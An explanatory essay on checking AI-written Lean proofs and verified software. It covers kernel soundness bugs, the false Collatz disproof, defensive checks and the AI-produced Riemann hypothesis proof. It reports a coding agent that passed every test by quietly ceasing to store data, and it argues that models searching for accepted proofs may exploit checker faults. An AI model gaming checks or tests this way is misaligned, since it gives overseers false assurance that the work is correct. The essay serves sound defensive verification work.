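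Another test is to have a model translate the formal statement back into prose and compare the result with the original. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* describes this as a round-trip check. It works best if the model has not seen the original, since otherwise it may repeat what the statement was supposed to say. The check would immediately expose the error in the theorem about primes, because the translation would begin with a prime number equal to 4.

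Translating the false Fermat theorem back into prose might not reveal the error, though. A correct translation is "for all natural numbers a, b and c, and every n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ". Many mathematicians start the natural numbers at 1 and would read this sentence as Fermat's theorem. A good prose version has to spell out such conventions, and Bastounis and colleagues add that someone must check that the translation back into prose is faithful.

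Testing small cases is an easy way to catch this kind of mistake. With n = 3, five of the 27 ways to choose a, b and c from 0, 1 and 2 are counterexamples to the false Fermat theorem. To test whether a statement is vacuous, one can look for an example that satisfies all its assumptions. The faithful theorem about primes passes because 3 is a prime greater than 2, while the other version fails because no prime equals 4. Lean can check that the example satisfies the assumptions, so a wrong example is unlikely to pass.

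But many theorems have no small cases. The groups in Connes's conjecture are infinite, so nobody can try their elements one by one. For some theorems, finding even one object that satisfies the assumptions is a research problem.

For such statements, it helps to prove facts that should follow if the definitions are right. Someone who doubted a definition of property (T) could try to prove in Lean that the group of integers under addition does not have it, and that a standard example, such as the group of three-by-three integer matrices with determinant 1, does. If either fact were false under the definition, the definition would be wrong. Similarly, the smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, so a definition of it that gave any other number would be wrong.

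Proving that a definition has the expected consequences makes it more credible but does not show that it is right, because a wrong definition can share many properties with the right one. For instance, two different finite simple groups each have 20,160 elements, so counting elements cannot tell them apart. Better tests check consequences that would fail if the definition contained a plausible mistake, and choosing them takes someone who knows the subject.

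Finally, people can write the statement before anyone looks for a proof, as they did in Anthropic's Fermat project. This stops a model from substituting an easier theorem and gives reviewers time to object before anyone has an exciting result to defend. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures repository collects such statements for open problems, and the long statement of the Hodge conjecture is a proposed addition.

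People misstate theorems too, and a formal statement is largely untested until someone tries to prove it. The attempt can reveal a mistake. If a model proves the formal version of a famous conjecture in twenty lines, or refutes it by setting every variable to zero, the most likely explanation is an error in the statement. Someone who understands the original problem then has to correct the statement, and the search for a proof starts again.

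## Whether the checker itself can be relied on

The case for formal checking assumes that a proof checker accepts no invalid step, whoever wrote the proof. In July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted an invalid step in a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, and a second kernel accepted the same proof. So the assumption is not strictly true of the checkers people use. It may still be close enough to rely on, depending on what kind of proof exposes faults in a checker and whether other checks catch them.

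### What has to be right

The reliability of a certificate from Lean depends on Lean's logic, the axioms the proof uses, the kernel's code, the software around the kernel, and the hardware.

If the logic allowed a proof of a contradiction, even a perfect kernel would accept it. In 1901 Bertrand Russell found such a contradiction in the set theory of the time by considering the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Hales explains that in type theory, on which Lean is based, such a set is a syntax error. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, so logicians compare Lean's logic with set theory instead. Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro found that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory is consistent with the added assumption that there are infinitely many "inaccessible" sizes of infinity. Set theorists have used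 this assumption for decades without finding a contradiction. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove the stronger result that any statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in that set theory.

Lean's three standard axioms express principles that most mathematicians use without comment. One, for example, allows choosing an element from any nonempty collection. Any axiom a user adds must also be true.

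The kernel's code has to apply the logic correctly. Lean's developers extended the kernel for version 4, partly to make it faster, and Carneiro noted in 2024 that they had introduced some soundness bugs in the process.

The kernel is only a few thousand lines long, but it needs a compiler to turn it into machine code, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, programs that store and load proofs, and an operating system. A fault in any of these, or in the computer's memory, could in principle make the kernel accept an invalid proof.

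### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly apply one rule, which is to halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. It contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes what went wrong. Three days after Kumar's post, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof. Everything follows from `False`, so the same bug could have "proved" any theorem. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan reported the bug.

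The kernel left out a check that the rules of Lean's logic require. Lean users can define new types in terms of other types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles such a definition by building a simpler one from it. In some unusual cases, part of the original definition did not appear in the simpler one, so the kernel never checked that part.

Ordinary users could not have run into this bug by accident. The elaborator, which turns a user's text into a proof term, checks the same part of the definition and would have reported an error. The false proof relied on a program that bypassed the elaborator and sent the definition directly to the kernel.

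The second kernel was nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. It makes the check that Lean's kernel was missing, but the Collatz proof passed a week-old version of nanoda that had an unrelated bug. The proof put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted where Lean's kernel didn't check. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean one. Kumar believes this timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report.

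A few days earlier, Patrick Hulin had found a different soundness bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel for bugs with an AI specialized in cybersecurity. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists that summer's fixes, five of them for definite soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the Collatz one. De Moura reports that nanoda caught all the mistakes Selsam's search found.

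Lean is not the only proof assistant in which people have found soundness bugs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, which discusses the Collatz case from outside the Lean community, acknowledges that Isabelle and many others have had them too.

### When the generator looks for loopholes

People built proof assistants for users who wanted their proofs to be correct. Such users make plenty of mistakes, but the kernel accepts a mistaken proof only if it happens to trigger a bug, and the bugs of July 2026 required very odd input.

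A language model that keeps trying until the checker accepts something is more likely than an ordinary user to exploit a fault in the checker. If the statement is false, no valid proof exists, so any proof the checker accepts must exploit a fault. If the statement is true but very hard to prove, exploiting a fault may take far less work than proving it. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training a model on the checker's verdicts, or simply keeping whichever attempt passes, selects for whatever the checker accepts, valid or not.

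The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends different precautions for honest and malicious proofs. An honest proof may contain mistakes, but its author meant it to be valid. A malicious proof contains code meant to mislead the user or exploit a bug, and the manual puts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category.

It is sensible to guard against models exploiting bugs in the checker, but there is little evidence that they do this unprompted. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean's kernels, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had explicitly asked it to. He regards the apparent examples as publicity stunts. He is well placed to hear of such cases, but some would be easy to miss. A false lemma in the middle of a million-line project might not attract the immediate attention that a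 disproof of the Collatz conjecture would.

A bug in a kernel also differs from the errors of a model judge. A judge that passes 5% of wrong proofs is slightly unreliable everywhere, while a kernel with an obscure bug gives the right verdict on practically every proof. But anyone who knows about the bug can make the kernel accept any claim, every time. A low average error rate therefore doesn't protect against a determined search for the bug, so users need some way to catch proofs that exploit it.

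After the Collatz case, some people suggested restricting the Lean feature that lets programs access the kernel directly. De Moura rejects this because an attacker could also write Lean's stored proof files directly or alter the computer's memory. The kernel has to reject a bad definition however it arrives.

### Five checks and what each one catches

Kevin Buzzard's first question about a Lean proof is whether its formal statement is faithful. His other three, listed in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), are whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem it is supposed to prove, and whether the proof depends on a kernel bug. Lean's manual gives practical steps for answering these.

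The code should be compiled in a sandbox, which limits what programs can read and change. Compiling a Lean project runs the programs inside it, and a malicious one could delete files or alter Lean itself, making every later check on that computer unreliable. Buzzard used a sandbox for Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because, as he writes on Xena, "who knows what AI-generated code will do". If the project compiles without errors, the kernel has normally accepted its proofs, so compiling catches ordinary invalid steps.

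Listing a theorem's axioms catches assumptions that the author never proved. Lean's editor shows blue check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, even if the proof relies on an unfinished lemma in another file. The command `#print axioms`, which lists the theorem's axioms, reveals that dependence.

Searching the source files for placeholders such as `sorry` shows where the gaps are, which the list of axioms does not. But the search can also find a `sorry` in a lemma that the main theorem never uses, so the list of axioms is the better test of the theorem.

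The list of axioms can also reveal a fault outside the kernel. Lean can speed up a long calculation by running it as compiled code and accepting the result without proof. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes finding a function for cutting up text whose compiled version did not match its logical definition. For one unusual input, the definition gave an empty piece of text and the compiled code gave the whole text. The company used this contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's editor showed the blue check marks, but the list of axioms had a fourth entry besides the standard three, which recorded that the proof relied on compiled code.

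The next step is to compare the theorem with a trusted copy of its statement. A project can change what familiar notation means, so a line that looks like the Riemann hypothesis may state something easier. To guard against this, somebody writes the statement in a separate file, using only definitions from a trusted library. According to Comparator's instructions, reproduced on ecosyste.ms, the tool then builds both projects in a sandbox and exports them to plain data files. It checks that every definition the statement depends on is the same in both, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the exported proof. Running the kernel again also catches any theorem that a program added to Lean's list of accepted results without a check.

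This shows that the project proves the statement in the trusted file, but not that the statement is faithful.

Finally, other kernels should check the same exported proof. This is the only one of these steps that catches a bug in Lean's own kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the Collatz bug got past even comparator. The example settings for comparator on Reservoir, Lean's package site, leave the alternative kernel nanoda off, so a user who copied them would have checked proofs with only the faulty kernel.

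The extra kernels also need to be independent and up to date. The old nanoda was independent, but it missed the false proof because of its own bug, so users in July needed a current version. The kernel lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's kernel, because Carneiro had closely followed the official code for that part. As with model judges, agreement between two checkers is much weaker evidence if they are likely to make the same mistakes.

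### Proving that a kernel is correct

Several kernels could still share a bug that nobody has found. A more ambitious remedy is to prove formally that a kernel never accepts a false theorem.

Carneiro has spent several years on lean4lean, a project that formalizes Lean's type theory and aims to prove that the kernel's code follows it. Carneiro proved an earlier version of Lean's logic sound in 2019, but that proof does not directly apply to Lean 4, which added features such as nested inductive types, the tree-like definitions involved in the Collatz bug. As of August 2026, lean4lean's consistency proof did not cover inductive types at all. De Moura thinks that completing this part would have exposed the bug.

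In October, de Moura expected the verification of lean4lean to be finished within a few months. In December, Breitner mentioned rumors that the missing theory was done, but only by AI and not yet published. Lean4lean is already useful as another kernel, but there is not yet a published proof that it is correct.

Breitner first tried to build a checker that would justify each of its own steps in set theory, but the extra work made it too slow. He then supervised Claude as it wrote a new kernel, con-leche, and a proof that the kernel is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, in which types become sets and a proof becomes a member of the set for its statement. `False` becomes the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it unless set theory is inconsistent.

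This rules out the kind of programming mistake behind the Collatz case. It does so without slowing down checking, since con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel.

However, the proof is about con-leche's source code, and computers run a compiled version. A bug in Lean's compiler or its supporting library could still make con-leche accept a false proof. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. Both kernels would accept a false proof only if a bug affected both compilers or their libraries.

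This is somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof. But a bug in the official kernel would matter here only if that proof exploited it, and people can run the proof through other kernels to look for such an exploit.

Lean has included the outside kernels con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean since October 2026. A single command, `lake check --paranoid`, runs them all along with a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory. The main practical difficulty now is the size of projects. One Lean project has passed 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of more than a billion. De Moura says the current way of using outside kernels can't handle projects that large.

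### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The 17-million-line proof that Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 severely tested these precautions. An AI had written it, no readable paper came with it, and it was presented as settling the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to Torres, Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At five minutes a page, one person would need more than ten working years to read them.

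The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered Buzzard's four questions in turn and certified that both the statement and the proof were correct.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had checked it. The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number and returns another. In Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, every point where the function returns zero has real part ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The statement also excludes the point 1, where the function is undefined but Lean still has to assign it a value. Nobody had to read thousands of lines of new definitions, as they would to check a formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups.

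Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof, which a fault in one person's computer can't explain. Volunteers also put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

Several kernels then checked the proof itself. The table shows results from the evening of 20 November, which Andrew Sutherland of MIT recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

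| Kernel | Verdict | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Official Lean kernel | accepted | replayed all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | accepted | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, latest version | accepted | just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | accepted | five files needed a higher limit on the number of steps |
| con-leche and con-ron, versions shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | no verdict | did not support one type used in the proof |

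The versions in the last row stopped when they reached something they could not handle, as a careful checker should. This does not count as a rejection.

Sutherland also confirmed that the project's Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which ruled out a doctored copy of the library. The theorem depended on only the three standard axioms. By the time of the certification, the Lean and Mathlib communities could also list con-ron and several third-party checkers, written in different programming languages, as having checked the exported proof. The export contains no executable code, so nothing hidden in the original project could interfere with the checking.

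The certification covers only the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's release also proves the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked all five main theorems, including this one, and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) that every check passed.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same five statements in less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein ran it through all six kernels that come with Lean, counting two versions of the official one, and all accepted it. The university's computers did not allow comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland ran the same check in a sandbox and got the same result.

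The short version is a rewrite of the original, so it is not independent evidence for the mathematical ideas. But it makes an accidental or deliberate exploit less likely, because the exploit would have had to survive the removal of more than 99% of the text. People could also feasibly read 76,000 lines, although at two minutes a line this would take one person more than a year of full-time work.

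Mathematicians will take longer to understand the proof. Rubinstein's guide for human readers reached 265 pages in its second draft and still depended on 13 hypotheses it did not prove. Mathematicians could know the theorem was true before anyone had written a proof they could follow.

### Why the regress can stop

DeMillo and Lipton object that the checker itself needs checking, and they are right that no chain of checks ends in certainty. According to The Lean Language Reference, even a thoroughly checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis would still depend on the assumptions that the logic is sound, that comparator and its sandbox work, and that no bug affects every kernel at once.

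But these assumptions are much easier to test than a language model's judgment. One person could read a kernel of 5,000 lines in about a month, at two minutes a line. A large language model has billions of numbers, and nobody can point to the ones that made it accept a wrong step. Gopinathan could reduce the Collatz proof to a small example, and the developers could add the missing check and test other kernels for the same fault. GPT-5.2 rejected a step that it had accepted in several other proofs, and nobody could fix that inconsistency by correcting a line of code.

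Kernel failures are also easy to recognize. A kernel that accepts a proof of `False` has a bug, and anyone can see this without knowing advanced mathematics. But to measure how often a model judge fails, experts have to read and label hundreds of proofs.

Compilers, operating systems and processors are harder to inspect because they are far too large for one person to read. But a fault in them could have caused a false acceptance of the Riemann proof only by turning a rejection into an acceptance in programs written in different languages, on many different machines. That is possible, but much less likely than two language models overlooking the same mistake.

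Premise 3 therefore needs a qualification. Any one kernel may accept an invalid step because of a bug, and a model that searches hard enough may find it. The premise is reasonable for a proof that uses only the standard axioms and that several current, independent kernels have accepted from an exported file. A certificate from one old kernel is weaker evidence, but its users can run the same proof through newer kernels, which will reject it if it depended on a bug that developers have since fixed.

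## Reasoning outside mathematics

The case for formal checking depends on people being able to state the claims that matter in the checker's language. Even mathematicians, who have had centuries of practice with exact definitions, get formal statements wrong. Most people ask language models for things other than mathematics, such as code, answers about rules, or arguments about the world. Code is the closest of these to mathematics because a program is already an exact text.

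### A sorting function that returns nothing

Before anyone can prove a program correct, somebody has to write its specification. Suppose a user wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in order. This function meets the specification:

```
def emptySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem emptySort_in_order (xs : List Nat) :
    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (emptySort xs) :=
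  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The first line defines a function that returns the empty list, `[]`, whatever list it receives. The theorem states that no item in the output is greater than a later one. An empty list has no items to be out of order, so Lean accepts the proof. A function that always returned 1, 2, 3 would also satisfy the theorem.

The user also has to require that the output contain each number exactly as many times as the input does. If the same numbers only had to appear, regardless of how often, a function could still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. With the exact count required, every input has only one correct output.

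The specification still doesn't limit how long the function takes. A function that tried every ordering until it found the right one would pass, but 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings.

Models exploit requirements that nobody enforces. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly ceasing to store the data. The result passed every test. A proof would also have missed the problem if the specification had left out storage.

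In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura suggests that when a program is hard to specify, the user and the AI first write a slow version that is obviously correct. The AI then writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same output. For sorting, the slow version could repeatedly pick out the smallest number left.

### Programs that models have helped to verify

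In the 2025 experiment at Galois, Claude formalized a computer science paper in Lean. More than 60% of the code was definitions, which a person would have had to audit.

Models were much faster by early 2026. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 took about 96 hours to write a 7,800-line proof that one stage of a compiler doesn't change what programs do. The author had spent several months writing a comparable proof by hand. This time the author chose the next task and explained the reasoning when the model got stuck, but wrote no proof code.

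A presentation on Lean's website reports a similar time saving. Ilya Sergey used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to verify a safety check in Move, a language for blockchain programs. Writing the 39,000 lines took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI.

The table lists four more projects from 2026, with what each one proved and some of what it left open. The last three are far larger than the Move proof.

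| Software | What the proof shows | Lines of proof | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| lean-zip, a compression library | Decompressing compressed data returns the original | 32,000 | Inputs of 1 GiB or more; reading ZIP archives |
| xv6, a small operating system | The console prints only what the user's commands allow | 1.6 million | Whether it prints anything; whether programs can leak data to each other |
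| Signal's messaging library | The code has specified security properties | 6.5 million | Whether 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules are right |
| 123 open-source libraries | Selected functions don't crash | 180 million | Inputs of 64 MB or more; most questions about whether the output is right |

Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, led the work on lean-zip. According to AI Engineer (2026), AI converted the original C library to Lean in about a week. The project continued after that, and it involved about 660 sessions with Claude over two months, according to the slides *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). De Moura explains that the model set the 1 GiB limit because it was enough to complete the proof. The compression format does not impose this limit.

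In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude to verify the xv6 kernel in 102 days. The kernel has only 6,657 lines of code, but each line needed about 240 lines of proof, ten times as many as in seL4, partly because the proof models the processor in much finer detail. The project still required much human work. The two researchers didn't have to read the proofs, but they designed the overall method and many of the specifications, and they wrote prompts totaling about three times the length of their paper.

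One of their theorems is that when a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of several listed errors, even with eight processor cores running at once and the power failing at any moment. But a system that never printed anything would also satisfy the theorem, just as the empty list satisfies the first specification for sorting. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point this out and note that running xv6 is enough to see that it does print, so they rely on a test for something their proof does not cover.

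Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that covered 123 libraries without writing a separate specification for each one. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to check for crashes. Claude turned these tests into proofs and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the proofs' total length as 180 million lines. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover every input under 64 MB, on a modeled processor and operating system. This is much stronger than a fuzz test, which covers only the inputs it tries. But a proof that a program never crashes doesn't show that its output is correct, and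 a decompressor that always returned an empty file could still meet that standard.

The Signal project proved more specific properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used a human-guided agent to write the specifications and autonomous agents to write the proofs. The proof is 250 times as long as the 26,000 lines that people have to trust, but reading those lines at two minutes each would still take one person about 22 working weeks.

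A high share of proved specifications can be misleading, because easy specifications can inflate it and a missing proof may mean the code is wrong. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of agents that build verified software, therefore counts a project as solved only if the agent proves every specification.

Most software will get less verification than this for now. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a complete web application in Lean. Its developer proved only a few properties and relied on standard test suites to define the rest.

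### What testing still has to find

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Claude spent a weekend looking for bugs in lean-zip without knowing that anyone had verified the code. Claude ran the program on about 105 million generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere.

One bug was in the unverified code that reads ZIP archives. When a 156-byte file listed the size of its contents as several exabytes, the program tried to reserve that much memory and crashed.

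The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. It calculates this sum with 64-bit numbers, which start again from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and may then write far more. The proofs about lean-zip had assumed that the runtime was correct.

Proofs about machine code, the instructions a processor runs, remove some of these assumptions. The Signal proofs are examples, and *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes another, which covers an entire Linux program, including its standard library. Such proofs don't rely on a compiler, but they rely on a formal description of the processor. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official description they used. Only tests on real hardware can show whether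 a chip behaves as its description says.

Specifications need testing too. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software and proved that it met its specifications, but some faults remained. One encoder worked for only one of its settings. Another function put the parts of a cryptographic key in the wrong order. Test cases with known answers, trial connections to other software and human review caught such faults. Donaldson therefore recommends reviewing and fuzzing specifications themselves. For example, we could test the sorting function's specification by pairing the input 3, 1, 2 with an empty output, which the first version would wrongly accept.

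Some bugs break rules that nobody has written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that these bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Trying to write the rules down can expose them even without a complete proof. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Claude Opus 5.5 formalized part of Anthropic's software and produced 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but not a way to establish whether the code is correct.

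Testing can also use such rules directly. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent infer properties that should always be true of a program, then check that these properties held on many generated inputs. The agent found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, which are among the most widely used Python packages.

### A refund policy with a missing exception

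Companies also use language models to answer questions about their rules. Suppose a shop refunds goods that are faulty or returned within 30 days, but never refunds digital goods. A customer has a faulty e-book, and the shop's chatbot says it is refundable.

A SAT solver can check this answer once someone has translated the policy into logic. Let F mean that the item is faulty, W that the customer returned it within 30 days, D that it is digital, and R that it is refundable.

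```
1.  not F or R         faulty goods are refundable
2.  not W or R         so are goods returned within 30 days
3.  not D or not R     digital goods are not refundable
4.  F                  this item is faulty
5.  D                  this item is digital
```

To check whether the answer follows, the solver adds its opposite, "not R", and searches for a way to make all six lines true. There isn't one, because lines 1 and 4 force R to be true. The answer therefore follows from the policy, and a program that stopped here would approve it.

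But the opposite answer passes the same test. If the solver adds R instead, lines 3 and 5 force R to be false, so again the six lines can't all be true. The policy therefore implies both that the e-book is refundable and that it isn't. It also implies every other statement, because everything follows from a contradiction.

A policy checker should therefore first test whether the rules and facts can all be true together. Here they can't, and the solver can report that lines 1, 3, 4 and 5 are enough to cause the conflict. The shop's policy doesn't specify what happens to faulty digital goods.

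Checking the rules without specifying an item would not reveal this, because lines 1 to 3 can all be true for a printed book. But the shop can use the solver to find which items cause a conflict. Three of the eight combinations of F, W and D are contradictory, namely those for digital goods that are faulty, recently returned, or both.

If the shop decides to refund faulty digital goods and limits line 3 to digital goods that work, the chatbot's answer follows from the rules and its opposite doesn't. However, a working e-book returned after a week still causes a conflict, so line 2 needs an exception as well. If the shop instead decides never to refund digital goods, it has to limit lines 1 and 2 to physical goods, and the chatbot's answer is wrong. The solver can test either version, but the shop has to choose between them, and consumer law may restrict its choice.

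The solver also started from the premise that the e-book was faulty. If the customer had written that some pages looked blurred on an old tablet, someone would have had to decide whether that counted as a fault.

Solvers already check some real policies. Galois notes that one runs a billion times a day as part of the security controls for Amazon's S3 storage service. Rules about who can open which files are well suited to this because they are already written in an exact language that computers enforce, so nobody has to translate them from prose.

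Checking a chatbot's answers is harder because both the policy and the answer are in prose. Amazon released a service for this in 2025, Automated Reasoning checks, and advertised accuracy of up to 99%. That figure is Amazon's own, and it doesn't show how many wrong answers the service approves, which matters most to a company that relies on it. The solver's logic is unlikely to be the main source of error, so a company would do better to test the whole service, including the translation from prose into logic, on its own policy and its customers' questions.

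Solvers could also check what AI agents do. In *Return of the Theorem*, Meijer (2026) proposes that a solver should have to show that each action is safe before an agent can take it. An action such as sending a file to an address is already a structured command, so it is easier to translate for the solver than a paragraph of advice. But a rule against sending confidential files still requires someone to decide which files are confidential.

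### When the premises are about the world

A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from certain premises, but not that the premises are true. If a model makes up the result of a medical trial, it can still give a valid proof based on that result.

Translating an argument into logic can also hide the point people disagree about. For example, someone might argue that a battery is safe because it passed a drop test, that safe batteries are allowed in aircraft cabins, and that this battery is therefore allowed in the cabin.

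If the translator uses one symbol for both uses of "safe", the argument is valid and the checker accepts it. But a drop test shows that the battery survives a fall, while the rule for aircraft is presumably about fire. With a separate symbol for each meaning, the checker rejects the argument, because no premise connects surviving a fall to not catching fire. That missing premise is the disputed point, and supporting it would take a fire test. So the result depends on whether the translator noticed that "safe" had two meanings.

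A valid argument can still have an uncertain conclusion if its premises are uncertain. Suppose such an argument needs five premises, each 95% likely to be true. The chance that at least one is false is at most 5 × 5% = 25%, so the conclusion is at least 75% likely. With 20 such premises, that upper bound reaches 100%, so the calculation no longer guarantees anything about the conclusion. A proof checker can verify the arithmetic, but the 95% estimates have to come from evidence.

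Many everyday arguments aren't deductively valid and don't need to be. For example, most people with a cough have nothing serious, so Sam, who has a cough, probably has nothing serious. This is reasonable until we learn that Sam's X-ray shows pneumonia. New information often overturns a probable inference like this one, but it can never undo a valid one. A checker can confirm that someone calculated a probability correctly, but not that they took the X-ray into account.

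The translator has to decide what vague words mean. If a contract requires delivery within a reasonable time and the translator writes "14 days", a solver will correctly report that a delivery on day 15 was late, but that result depends on the translator's decision that 15 days was unreasonable.

People can sometimes replace a vague idea, such as privacy, with an exact one. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about people. It requires that adding or removing one person's data change the probability of any published result very little. Lean's presentation describes SampCert, which Amazon uses in one of its products and which contains more than 12,000 lines of proof about programs that meet this standard. The standard lets a proof checker verify claims about privacy, but someone still has to decide how small the change in probability should be.

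### Where formal checking pays

Formal checking is most useful when people can agree on an exact specification, many others will rely on the result, and mistakes have serious consequences. Compression, cryptography and operating systems fit this description well.

Formal proof checking used to suit only software that rarely changed. Donaldson mentions that updating the proofs for one new feature in seL4 took about a person-year. He also cites growing evidence that language models are good at repairing proofs, which would make checking practical for programs that change more often.

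For other tasks, a checker can settle part of the question:

| Task for a model | What a checker can settle | What else the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Write an encryption library | Whether the code meets its specification | Review of the specification and tests on real hardware |
| Build an online shop | Whether the code can ever charge for an order twice | Tests with customers |
| Answer a question about a benefits policy | Whether the answer follows from the translated rules | Someone to confirm the facts and the translation |
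| Argue that a drug works | Whether the statistical formulas are right | A well-run trial |
| Advise someone on whether to change jobs | Very little | Knowledge of the person, and judgment |

One answer can contain several of these kinds of reasoning. If a model recommends a dose of medicine for a child, a checker can confirm that the model multiplied the dose per kilogram by the child's weight and stayed below the stated maximum. Someone still has to weigh the child, and a doctor has to decide whether the medicine is right for the illness.
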